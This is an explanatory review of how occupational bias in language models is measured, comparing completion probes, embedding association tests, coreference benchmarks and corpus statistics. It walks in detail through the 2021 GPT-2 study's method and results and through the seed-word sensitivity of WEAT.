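# Measuring occupational bias in language models: sampled completions compared with embedding tests, coreference benchmarks and corpus statistics

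## Occupational bias and four ways to measure it in language models

Occupational bias in a language model is a systematic difference in the jobs the model links to different social groups, or in the groups it links to a job. A model has such a bias if it completes "The woman works as a" with "nurse" far more often than it does "The man works as a". Most research concerns men and women, though some covers ethnicity, religion, sexuality or age. The practical worry is mostly about hiring. Employers now use language models to screen candidates, and Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) warn in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* that biases from the training text can lead to unequal treatment of applicants.

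Researchers disagree about how to measure occupational bias in language models. In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, a 2021 study of OpenAI's GPT-2, Kirk, Jun and colleagues argued for the most direct method, which is to have the model complete sentences many thousands of times and count the jobs it names. They gave one reason for using completions and one against each of three rival methods. To follow their argument, a reader needs to know how a model produces text and what a bias score compares.

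### From scores to sentences

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers who use language models, says that a model has a fixed vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. In Barolo's illustration, a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and ever smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens.

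Neural language models "are not inherently generative", according to *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023), so a separate procedure, the sampler, is needed to produce text. It picks one token, adds it to the text and passes the longer text back to the model for the next round. The resulting text is called a completion.

The simplest sampler always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same completion every time. Others draw at random, usually after reshaping the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides every score before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescaling. If "nurse" is twice as probable as "teacher" at temperature 1, it is four times as probable at temperature 0.5 and about 1.4 times as probable at temperature 2. Two other settings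 remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

For a job that fits in one token, a researcher with access to the model's probabilities can read the number off directly. Longer continuations have too many possible forms to list, so researchers draw a large sample and count. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calculates that with a vocabulary of 50,000, a stretch of 20 tokens can take about 9.5 × 10^93 forms. The counts depend on both the model and the sampler. If a one-token job has a probability of 14%, random draws at temperature 1 will produce it about 14% of the time, while a sampler that always takes the most likely token will produce it every time or never.

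A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues an instruction as it would any other text. Post-training makes it follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines post-training as all training after the large-scale text prediction. Developers usually start with examples of requests and good answers, then train the model towards the answers that people prefer. Both steps change the probabilities of the next token, so both can change an occupational bias.

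Gadhia and colleagues tracked this in OLMo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They had four successive versions write stories about workers whose gender the prompt didn't specify. The odds that the worker was a woman were 3.14 times as high in the final version as in the base model. The base model also needed a different kind of prompt from the post-trained versions. It got the opening of a story to continue, while they got an instruction to write one. GPT-2, which the 2021 study tested, is a base model.

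### Two directions

There are two ways to state a link between groups and jobs. The first is the probability of a job given a group, written p(job | group). *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B made 44% of its male profiles software engineers, compared with 10% of its female profiles. The second is the probability of a group given a job, p(group | job). *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) measures this by counting the pronouns that 22 models produced when they completed neutral sentences about occupations.

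An invented job will serve as the running example. It appears in 14% of a model's completions about women and in 1% of its completions about men. With 1,000 prompts for each group, that makes 140 mentions for women and 10 for men, so women account for 140 of 150 mentions, or 93%. The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

p(woman | job) = p(job | woman) × p(woman) / [p(job | woman) × p(woman) + p(job | man) × p(man)]

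Here p(woman) is the share of prompts about women, which the researcher sets. With 1,000 prompts about women and 9,000 about men, the same model would yield 140 mentions for women and 90 for men, and women's share would fall to 61%. Anyone who converts one direction into the other therefore has to state the mix of prompts or reweight it to match a real population.

The conversion also loses information. A job that appears in 1.4% of completions about women and 0.1% of those about men also gives 93%, though the model names it a tenth as often. If a model assigns women to only a few jobs, p(job | group) shows this, but p(group | job) can miss it.

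When the researcher names the job and lets the model supply the gender, as Gadhia and colleagues did, the result also depends on the model's own mix of men and women. Suppose a model writes about women 70% of the time when given no hint, and its links between groups and jobs are the same as in the running example. The invented job would then be 97% female, compared with 93% in the completions from equal numbers of prompts.

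### Biased compared with what?

Whether 93% is too high depends on what the figure should be. Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, define social bias as the divergence of observed associations from reference associations, which someone has to choose. Their default measure sums the absolute differences between the two sets of shares.

Take equal shares as the reference, so that half the mentions should be women. The running example then scores |0.933 − 0.5| + |0.067 − 0.5|, or about 0.87, where the maximum is 1. Now take the labour market. If women hold 90% of these jobs in reality, the score drops to 0.07. It is also 0.07 if women hold 97% of them, although in that case the model links the job to women less than the labour market does. (The measure has no sign, so a reader has to check the direction separately.)

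Using equal shares as the reference fits the view that a model should infer nothing about a person's job from their gender, but a model that met this standard would describe actual workforces wrongly. Using labour market shares keeps the description accurate but carries over whatever discrimination shaped that market. The figures usually come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which limits the standard to one country and two genders. Gadhia and colleagues use these figures as a point of reference and state that they are not a target. Kirk and colleagues ask whether models should "reflect or correct" existing inequalities and leave the question open.

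Equal accuracy is a different standard because it needs a task with right answers. "The woman works as a" has no correct ending, but a question about which person a pronoun refers to often has a correct answer. A researcher can check whether a system answers such questions correctly as often when the answer goes against a stereotype as when it fits one. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes a broader standard called "capability fairness", which requires performance to be equal across groups or to differ only for a justifiable reason. A model could pass an equal-accuracy test and still name the invented job fourteen times as often for women as for men.

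The choice of standard depends on who is being harmed. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as jobs or credit, unfairly between groups. Representational harm, which includes stereotyping, arises when a system shows a group in a less favourable light, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds quality of service as a third dimension, which is close to equal accuracy.

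Completion counts bear directly on representational harm because they count the stereotyped text itself. To show allocational harm, a researcher needs to examine a decision about somebody, such as which applicants a system shortlists. Of the 146 papers on bias that Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues surveyed, 30 cited allocational harm as a motive, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Kirk and colleagues discuss both kinds of harm, saying that linking women to caring jobs may spread a stereotype, which may then affect expectations about who suits a job.

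### The thing measured and the instrument

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought social scientists' terms for this sort of gap to the study of computer systems. A construct is the abstract thing a researcher wants to know about, and an operationalization is the procedure used to measure it. For example, socioeconomic status is a construct, and income is a common operationalization that understates the status of an artist with a large fortune and small earnings.

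With language models, the construct might be "how strongly this model links women to this job". One operationalization counts the job titles the model writes after one fixed opening, and another measures the distance between two lists of numbers inside the model. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge evaluators of generative AI to separate disputes about the concept from disputes about the instrument. For example, two researchers may disagree about the same 93% because they hold different standards, or because one distrusts the count.

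Reliability and validity are the usual tests of an instrument. A reliable instrument gives similar results when someone repeats the measurement. Jacobs and Wallach describe a statistical measure of teaching that gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience, a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability hardly changes that fast. For completions, chance alone is a modest problem. If the true rate is 14%, the rate measured from 1,000 completions about women will usually be within about two percentage points of it, and more completions narrow the range. Bommasani and Liang's protocol also requires a reliable measure to stay stable when the researcher changes its settings or word lists.

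A test is valid to the degree that it measures what it is meant to measure. A test could return 14% every time and still reflect a quirk of one sentence opening. Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity, and two matter most for comparing bias tests. Convergent validity means a measure agrees with other sound measures of the same construct. Predictive validity means it predicts related facts that are not part of the measure, as height partly predicts weight. A valid test of occupational bias should therefore predict something about how the model handles people and jobs in other contexts.

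### The four methods

In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) sort bias metrics by whether they use the model's internal representations, the probabilities it assigns, or the text it generates. The methods that Kirk and colleagues compare only partly fit this scheme, since one of them doesn't require a model.

A completion probe measures bias in the text a model generates. The researcher writes a prompt template, which is a fixed opening with a slot in it, such as "The [group] works as a". The researcher fills the slot with an identity term, such as "woman" or a first name, then samples many completions and counts the jobs that appear. Some templates have a slot for a job instead, and the researcher counts the groups that appear.

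Embedding association tests use a model's internal representations of words, called embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. The best-known test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), compares how close two sets of words, such as female and male terms, are to two other sets, such as family and career terms. The researcher chooses the seed words that make up all four sets.

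A coreference benchmark is a set of sentences that tests which person a system takes a pronoun to refer to. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The worker told the nurse that he has completed the task". Two such benchmarks, WinoBias and Winogender, use a standard of equal accuracy, under which a system should do about as well on sentences that defy occupational stereotypes as on those that follow them.

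Corpus statistics measure how often words occur together in a body of text. A common choice is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often two words, such as "she" and "engineer", occur together than they would by chance. PMI is zero when the words occur together exactly as often as they would by chance, and it can be computed for any text, whether people or a model wrote it.

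### The argument for completions

Kirk and colleagues make their case in a single paragraph of their review of earlier work. Set out as premises, it runs as follows.

1. Completions are the model's natural form of output. A generative model continues text, so a test that samples continuations examines it in what the paper calls its most "natural" form.
2. Embedding association tests depend on seed words. A researcher who used WEAT would have to make more rule-of-thumb choices, because its results vary heavily with the words that go in at the start.
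3. Coreference benchmarks are ambiguous. They suffer from "frequent ambiguities and unstated assumptions", a charge that Kirk and colleagues take from Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues.
4. Corpus statistics confound generation with measurement. They need a pre-generated corpus, that is, a body of text that exists before anyone applies the measure. If the researcher has to produce that text from templates first, a high score might come from the way the text arose or from the bias it is supposed to reveal.

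Kirk and colleagues conclude from these premises that completions are the "best suited" method for generative language models. Because this claim compares methods, a fault in another method supports it only to the extent that completion probes don't share that fault.

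## How a completion probe works: the GPT-2 study of 2021

Kirk and colleagues built their completion probe on two projects from 2019. Both had GPT-2 continue short openings about people, and neither counted jobs.

For *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), Sheng, Chang and colleagues wrote five openings about work, such as "XYZ worked as" and "XYZ earned money by", and five about respect, such as "XYZ was known for". They replaced XYZ with one of six groups, such as "The woman" or "The gay person". For each group they sampled 500 completions about work and 500 about respect, or about 100 per opening. The usual tool for measuring bias in such text was sentiment analysis, which rates wording as positive, neutral or negative, but two popular programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. The team therefore defined a new score called regard, which measures how a sentence makes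 its subject look to most people.

Annotators rated the same texts for sentiment and for regard. The two ratings correlated at 0.95 for the openings about respect but at only 0.70 for those about work. Descriptions of jobs mostly use neutral words, so sentiment is a poorer guide to regard in them. An automatic regard classifier then rated GPT-2's completions about work more negatively for women than for men, for Black people than for White people, and for gay people than for straight people.

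Regard still misses much occupational bias. The annotators' instructions list "XYZ worked as a waitress at the hotel down the street" as an example of neutral regard, so a model that described every woman as a waitress would score as neutral towards women.

The term "bias probe" comes from an OpenAI report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), and means an input designed to bring out what a model tends to write. OpenAI's researchers prompted two larger versions of GPT-2 with phrases such as "The victim" and "Police describe the suspect as", collected at least 100 completions of each and sorted them into categories. In these tests, GPT-2 mostly described criminals as men. None of the published examples concerns a job. The researchers named a role in the prompt and counted the groups that appeared in the completions, which is the reverse of the 2021 study's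 method.

Kirk and colleagues, who posted their first version in February 2021, named a group in each prompt and counted the jobs in GPT-2's completions. They dropped sentiment scores as potentially noisy and used only one of the five openings about work, so that differences in wording would not add variation. They also combined traits, as in "The Hispanic woman", and compared the results with US employment figures. Their samples were far larger. For a rate of 14%, going from 100 completions to 7,000 narrows the margin of error from about seven percentage points to about one.

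### From prompts to a table of jobs

The main template is "The [X][Y] works as a", where Y is "man" or "woman". X is either blank or one of 13 labels covering four ethnicities, five religions, two sexualities and two political leanings. That makes 28 prompts. Kirk and colleagues sampled each prompt 7,000 times, for 196,000 completions.

The other template, "[Z] works as a", takes a first name. The researchers drew 20 popular male names and 20 popular female names for each of five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) from lists on Wikipedia. They sampled 1,000 completions for each of the 200 names, which brought the total to 396,000 completions.

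Both templates end in "a", and this restricts the answers a little. "Accountant", "electrician" and "engineer" cannot follow directly, though "software engineer" can.

The model was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers chose it because it had more downloads (526,000 in May 2021) than any other text generator on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They left the sampler at its default settings, a top-k of 50 and a temperature of 1, to see what a non-expert would get from the model. They also capped each sentence at ten words to keep the text close to the job.

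To find the jobs, the researchers used Stanford CoreNLP, whose named-entity recognition labels people, places and other categories in text, including job titles. It found no title in 10.6% of the sentences about labelled groups and 19.6% of those about names, and the researchers discarded these sentences. They included "The man works as a volunteer" and one about a man who worked as a "maintenance man". The share discarded was roughly even across groups, so the comparison between men and women was probably little affected.

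The extraction step limits which jobs the study could count. According to Stanford NLP, the group that maintains CoreNLP, the job-title label relies on a default set of text patterns, many of them plain list entries. GPT-2 could generate any job, but the study did not count jobs that matched none of those patterns.

The researchers then had to decide which job titles to count as the same job. They merged "nurse" with "nurse practitioner" but kept "professor" apart from "assistant professor", and "waiter" apart from "waitress". They counted a sentence with two jobs once for each job. A separate "waitress" entry will be almost entirely female, however the model associates gender with waiting tables. GPT-2 assigned the job of waitress to 14% of women and waiter to 4% of men, so a merged entry would be roughly 78% female.

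Finally, for most of the analysis, they excluded any job that appeared in fewer than 0.25% of the completions in its category. For the plain prompts, "The man works as a" and "The woman works as a", the cutoff was 35 mentions in 14,000 completions. The remaining jobs covered 81% of the mentions for those prompts and 76% for the name prompts. A job that appeared only in completions about women had to appear in at least 0.5% of them to be kept.

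The result is a table of counts, with a row for each job and a column for each group. The table depends on the wording of the template, the sampler settings, the extraction tool, the merging rules and the cut-off. Kirk and colleagues still object that WEAT would require more rule-of-thumb choices than their method.

### Fewer jobs for women

The GPT-2 figures are now of historical interest because they describe a very small base model from 2019. The study remains useful for its method, which researchers still use. For example, *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* lists the jobs that Llama 3.1 70B gave to men and women, and the top five cover 98% of the male profiles and 94% of the female ones.

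GPT-2 produced a narrower range of jobs for women than for men. Eight jobs made up half the output for women, compared with 16 for men. It took 43 jobs to cover 90% of the output for women and 66 for men.

The researchers also computed a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when all jobs are equally common, to nearly 1, when a single job accounts for all completions. It was 0.951 for women and 0.933 for men. This difference looks much smaller than the one between eight jobs and 16 because both lists include many jobs that GPT-2 named only a few times, which pushes both coefficients close to 1. The coefficient was still higher for women when ethnicity, religion, sexuality or politics was added to the prompt, ranging from 0.951 to 0.958 for women and from 0.929 to 0.942 for men.

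The most frequent jobs show the same pattern. The last column of the table below gives the share of people in each group who hold one of that group's five most common jobs, based on US figures for 2019. These jobs often differ from GPT-2's top five.

| Group in the prompt | GPT-2's three most frequent jobs | GPT-2's top five, combined | US top five, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | waitress 14%, nurse 11%, maid 6% | 41% | 17% |
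| Asian woman | waitress 14%, maid 11%, nurse 8% | 42% | 18% |
| Black woman | waitress 18%, nurse 10%, maid 7% | 44% | 21% |
| Hispanic woman | waitress 16%, nurse 14%, receptionist 7% | 48% | 18% |
| White woman | waitress 17%, nurse 11%, maid 7% | 44% | 18% |
| Man | security guard 8%, manager 5%, waiter 4% | 24% | 14% |
| Asian man | waiter 9%, security guard 7%, manager 4% | 27% | 21% |
| Black man | security guard 8%, waiter 7%, bartender 5% | 29% | 18% |
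| Hispanic man | security guard 9%, janitor 7%, waiter 7% | 33% | 19% |
| White man | waiter 6%, security guard 6%, janitor 5% | 25% | 15% |

GPT-2 exaggerated how concentrated each group's jobs are, and much more for women than for men. Official statistics divide work into 567 categories, and finer categories lower the share of workers in any top five. But Kirk and colleagues report that GPT-2 still concentrated women's jobs too much when they used the same categories for its output and the official statistics.

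A single bias score would have hidden most of this. For example, the average gap between men and women across a fixed set of jobs could not distinguish a model that spreads women across 40 typically female jobs from one that describes nearly all of them as waitresses or nurses.

A fixed set also contains only what its author thought of. "Prostitute" was GPT-2's fourth most frequent job for Black women, at 5%, and more than 90% of its mentions under the plain prompts were for women. The word appeared in the counts without anyone having to suspect it beforehand, though Sheng's team had noticed it too. The researchers found only three jobs that GPT-2 gave about equally to men and women: writer, reporter and sales representative.

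### Separating gender from other traits

Because the prompts combine traits, the researchers could ask whether "Hispanic woman" has an effect of its own, beyond the effects of "Hispanic" and "woman". They tested this with logistic regression, which works with odds instead of probabilities. If a job has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. For one job and one ethnicity, the equation is

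log [p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ × Woman + β₂ × Hispanic + β₃ × (Hispanic × Woman)

"Woman" is 1 if the prompt says "woman" and 0 if it says "man". "Hispanic" is 1 if the prompt says "Hispanic" and 0 if it doesn't. The full equation for ethnicity has a pair of terms like the last two for each of the four ethnic groups. β₀ is the baseline, which represents the prompt "The man works as a" with no other label.

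In the running example, the model names the invented job in 1% of completions about men and 14% of those about women, which is an increase in the odds by a factor of about 16. Suppose it names the job for 2% of Hispanic men, roughly double the odds for men in general. If the two effects simply combined, the odds for a Hispanic woman would be about 32 times the starting odds, a probability of 25%. If the model names the job for 20% of Hispanic women instead, the interaction term, β₃, accounts for the difference, and here it is −0.27. The interaction is zero when the combination of traits adds nothing to the separate effects.

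The equation has as many coefficients as there are groups, so it reproduces the observed rates and makes no new prediction. It is useful for splitting the rates into parts and testing whether each part could be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues fitted 262 such regressions, one for each frequent job in each of four categories. The results by category were as follows.

| Category | Regressions | Gender term significant | Interaction terms significant |
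|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 55 | 71% | 16% (White) to 38% (Hispanic) |
| Religion | 64 | 61% | 19% (Buddhist) to 33% (Jewish) |
| Sexuality | 72 | 61% | 26% (straight) to 35% (lesbian) |
| Politics | 71 | 59% | 24% (conservative) to 30% (liberal) |

"Significant" means p < 0.05, a threshold that about 5% of the terms would pass by chance if there were no effects. The share of interactions that pass is well above 5%, so some of them are real. With 7,000 completions per prompt, however, even a small difference can be significant, so how much each term improves the fit is a better guide to the size of its effect. On a scale from 0 (no better than a constant rate) to 1 (a perfect fit), the gender term added 3.3 percentage points on average and the interactions added 0.4.

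Gender changed how often GPT-2 named most of the frequent jobs. Combining gender with another trait made a further, usually small, difference for about three in ten of them. The abstract calls intersectional interactions "highly relevant" to the jobs GPT-2 names, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

The averages hide some striking cases. When a prompt included a religion, GPT-2 began assigning religious jobs to Christians, Buddhists and Jews. Most of the nuns were Buddhist women, and most of the rabbis were Jewish men. Hindu men and women got secular jobs such as bouncer and massage therapist. GPT-2 also assigned the job of waitress to 4% of gay men, an association that a test of gender alone could not have detected.

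GPT-2's completions made 4% of Buddhist men monks. Kirk and colleagues calculated that, for this to be true in the United States, each of the country's roughly 1,000 Buddhist centres would need more than 70 monks. They also note that practising a religion differs from having a writer call you "a Buddhist". Writers tend to mention a man's religion when it matters to the story. GPT-2 learned from such writing, so a completion probe partly measures when people choose to mention a trait.

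### Comparison with the US workforce

To test whether the jobs GPT-2 generated were more segregated by gender than real ones, the researchers matched 44 of its 50 most frequent job titles to categories in the 2019 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. "Clerk" and "technician" spanned too many categories to match, and four others, including "prostitute", had no entry.

They also had to correct for their mix of prompts. Equal numbers of prompts imply a workforce in which each of the eight combinations of gender and ethnicity makes up 12.5%, which is far from the truth. They therefore multiplied each group's share of a job by a scaling factor:

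γ(c) = G(c) × E(c) / D(c)

For a group c, G(c) is its gender's share of the real workforce, E(c) is its ethnicity's share and D(c) is its share of the prompts. G(c) × E(c) / D(c) is 0.47 × 0.777 / 0.125, or about 2.9, for White women and 0.47 × 0.065 / 0.125, or about 0.24, for Asian women. Multiplying G by E assumes that women make up the same share of workers in every ethnic group, which the researchers assumed because the official figures lacked that breakdown.

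In the running example, with gender alone, women are 47% of the workforce and 50% of the prompts, so their factor is 0.94, and the factor for men is 1.06. Scaling changes the invented job's shares from 93.3% to 87.7% for women and from 6.7% to 7.1% for men. These add up to only 94.8%, so each has to be divided by that total to get proper shares. The results are 92.5% and 7.5%, the same as Bayes' theorem gives for a workforce that is 47% female. The paper includes the multiplication but not the division.

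The researchers calculated that GPT-2 ranked jobs from most male to most female in much the same order as the US figures do. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of jobs and runs from −1 (every pair in the opposite order) to 1 (every pair in the same order). Tau was 0.628, which means that about 81% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

Jobs also appeared less segregated by gender in GPT-2's completions than in reality. In jobs where women hold less than 25% of posts, GPT-2's share of women was 8.7 percentage points too high on average. In jobs where women hold more than 75%, it was 6.5 points too low. Exceptions included bus drivers, where GPT-2 produced too few women, and social workers, where it produced too many. Kirk and colleagues suggest that unusual cases may be over-represented in the training text because a male nurse is more noteworthy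 than a female one.

At least part of this pull towards parity may have more ordinary explanations. If a job is 95% female, a model can overshoot by at most five points but undershoot by up to 95, so errors of any kind tend to look like a pull towards the middle. The missing division could also contribute. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, it would have lowered women's share of heavily female jobs by two to six points more than a proper reweighting does, which is a large part of the 6.5 points. It would explain almost none of the 8.7 points in male jobs, where the same error would raise women's share by less than one point.

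The pattern also doesn't hold for all language models. In the tests by Gadhia and colleagues, the base version of OLMo 3 gave a higher share of women than the 2025 US figures for nearly all of 84 jobs.

The researchers' claim that GPT-2 was especially accurate for Asian and Black workers is doubtful. It rests on the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between GPT-2's shares and the real ones. The error was 0.0238 for women as a whole, a typical gap of about 15 points, and 0.0004 for Asian women, a gap of about two points. But Asian women make up only around 3% of the workforce, which leaves little room for a large gap. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement in rank order regardless of the size of the shares, was lowest for the Asian group, at 0.428, and highest for the White group, at 0.664.

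The study found that GPT-2's output was fairly close to reality on who holds a given job, but far from it on which jobs a given group holds. The two comparisons can give different results for the same job. GPT-2 made 7% of Hispanic women maids, compared with 5% who are maids, housekeepers or cleaners in the US data. Yet Hispanic women's share of these jobs was 34 points lower in GPT-2's output than in the US data, because GPT-2 made so many other women maids too. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the bias lies in how often GPT-2 gives women the same few jobs.

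### Names, sampler settings and a second model

First names had a much weaker effect than labels. "Writer" and "consultant" were the two most frequent jobs for both male and female names in all five regions, and the jobs were about equally concentrated for the two genders. GPT-2 still produced "nurse" and "receptionist" more often for female names and "mechanic" more often for male names.

Kirk and colleagues find this reassuring for the automated screening of CVs, which usually contain a name and no label such as "Black woman". The result does not fully support that conclusion, because GPT-2 may have failed to recognise the gender of many names, and a more capable model would make fewer such mistakes. The wording may also play a part, since a sentence such as "Maria works as a" resembles the author note at the end of an article, and people in those notes are often writers and consultants.

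The researchers ran two checks on their results. In the first, they repeated the plain prompts with different sampler settings, drawing 1,000 completions for each setting and gender. With top-k at 1, GPT-2 gave only one job for each gender. At the default top-k of 50, it gave 228 different jobs for men and 250 for women. The variety of jobs depends on the sampler as well as the model.

The check supports little else, because its published figures are inconsistent. With top-k set to 10, the five most frequent jobs reportedly make up only 4.3% of the output for women, while 11 jobs make up 95%. If 11 jobs cover 95%, the top five must cover at least 43%. At the default settings, the top five make up 20.5% for women, half the 41% in the main results. The output for women also needed more jobs to reach 95% than the output for men (97 against 82), although the main finding is that women's jobs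 are less varied.

The second check is more convincing. The researchers gave the same prompts to XLNet, then the second most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face. Six jobs made up half its output for women, and nine made up half for men. The top five covered 54% for women and 32% for men. Some of the jobs differed from GPT-2's. "Maid" made up 27% of the output for women, and "carpenter", the most common job for men, made up 11%. XLNet often returned an empty completion, which the researchers say made its output look even more concentrated. The contrast was also less clear when the prompts included labels, because the Gini coefficients for men and women overlapped. Still, both models gave women a narrower range of jobs under the plain prompts.

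The paper lists several limits. Its benchmark is the US labour market, although the names come from five regions. There were no detailed employment figures by religion, sexuality or politics, so for these traits the study can show differences between groups but not whether they match actual employment. Official statistics also leave out informal work. If people often use "prostitute" as an insult, GPT-2's use of the word may reflect that rather than an association with the job.

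The study covers only men and women, though the researchers also tried the prompt "The womxn works as a", using a spelling that some feminists adopt to include transgender women and non-binary people. Some completions named stereotyped roles such as "drag queen". In others, the word did not refer to a person, as in "The womxn works as a battery".

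## Embedding association tests and their dependence on seed words

The evidence supports Kirk and colleagues' second premise, that embedding association tests depend on the seed words a researcher picks. But researchers also pick the words in a completion prompt, so this is a weaker reason to prefer completions than it seems.

### How the test works

An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, often about 300 of them. Each list is like an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers usually measure how close two words are by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

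Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan built WEAT on this measure in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They modeled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words into paired categories. People tend to be faster when a pairing fits an association they already have. WEAT uses the cosine instead of reaction time.

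Two of the four lists of seed words, X and Y, contain target words, such as typically female jobs and typically male jobs. The other two, A and B, contain attribute words, such as female terms ("she", "woman") and male terms ("he", "man"). Each target word w gets a score:

s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

A positive score means that w is closer to the female terms. The effect size then compares the two lists of targets:

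effect size = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / standard deviation of the scores in X and Y together

The effect size cannot exceed 2, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) noted in an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. It reaches 2 when all the words in X share one score and all the words in Y share a lower one.

A permutation test shows whether the difference could be due to chance. The researcher pools X and Y, splits the pool into two equal halves in every possible way and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger difference than the original lists. With eight words in each list, there are 12,870 splits. (The 2017 paper's prose has the test shuffling the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the targets.)

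An example with invented cosines shows how much one seed word can matter. Suppose "nurse" has a cosine of 0.50 with "she", 0.40 with "woman" and 0.30 with both "he" and "man". The female average is 0.45 and the male average is 0.30, so the score is 0.15 towards female. Replacing "woman" with "lady", which has a cosine of only 0.10 with "nurse", lowers the female average to 0.30 and the score to zero, even though the embedding has not changed.

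A full test with two lists of jobs is less sensitive to the choice of seed words. Suppose list X contains "nurse" (0.15) and "maid" (0.05), and list Y contains "engineer" (−0.15) and "mechanic" (−0.05). The effect size is 1.79. If "lady" is far from all jobs, the swap might lower all four scores by 0.15, which would leave the effect size unchanged. If the swap lowers only the score for "nurse" by 0.15, the gap between the lists' mean scores shrinks from 0.20 to 0.125, but the effect size falls only to 1.69 because the standard deviation also shrinks.

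This stability has a drawback, because the effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate but not how big the gap between them is. Dividing all four scores by ten would shrink the gap tenfold and leave the effect size at 1.79.

### What embeddings contain about jobs

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten WEATs, mostly with word lists from psychology. In one, male names were closer to career words such as "executive" and "salary", and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. To study particular jobs rather than careers in general, they used a variant, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It scores one word at a time, dividing s(w, A, B) by the standard deviation of the word's cosine similarities with all the gender terms.

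Caliskan and colleagues applied this variant to 50 job titles in GloVe, an embedding built from 840 billion tokens of web text. The seeds were eight female terms, such as "sister" and "hers", and eight male ones. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in each job in US figures for 2015. When they repeated the analysis with a different embedding, word2vec trained on Google News, the two sets of job scores correlated at 0.88.

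GPT-2's completions ranked jobs with a Kendall's tau of 0.628 against the US workforce, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83 if the data are roughly normal. The comparison with the embedding test is rough because the two studies used different jobs and years, but it gives no sign that the embedding test was worse at recovering who holds which job.

The test was limited to single words because GloVe has no entries for phrases. The researchers shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped titles they couldn't shorten. Such a test could have included "security guard", GPT-2's most frequent job for men, only as "guard".

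An embedding's gender scores for jobs contain something beyond employment statistics, so a correlation of 0.90 with the labour market doesn't show that they are accurate rather than biased. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), Garg and colleagues tried to predict each job's score from both the actual share of women in the job and online workers' ratings of how strongly people stereotype it as male or female. The scores followed the stereotype ratings more closely than the actual shares.

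### What changes when the seeds change

To run a standard WEAT on jobs, a researcher first has to sort the jobs into male and female lists. The default lists in *VERB* (2021), a tool for examining methods that remove bias from embeddings, are "doctor, engineer, lawyer, mathematician, banker" for men and "homemaker, receptionist, dancer, maid, nurse" for women. With these lists, the test can show how well an embedding matches a stereotype the researcher already had in mind, but it cannot reveal bias in jobs that are not on the lists.

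*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) examines where lists of seed words come from. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused seeds from earlier bias research, and six borrowed them from the social sciences. Many gave no reason for their choice, and in one case Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list.

Some of the seed lists overlapped with the concepts they might be compared with. A set of words for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether domestic work is associated with female terms would partly compare female terms with themselves. One set the researchers tested as female seeds included "nanny" and "librarians", so using it to study occupational bias would be circular.

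To see how much the choice of seed words matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained word2vec embeddings on *New York Times* articles from spring 2016, Wikipedia articles and Goodreads book reviews. For each collection, they trained a separate embedding on each of 20 random resamples to distinguish the effect of the seeds from chance variation in the text.

In one test they imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviews of history and biography portray women more negatively than reviews of romances do. They took six published sets of female seeds and measured how close each was to a list of unpleasant words. The six sets gave similar results for romances but widely varying results for history and biography. With some sets the two genres looked alike, and with others they differed a lot, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which seed set they used.

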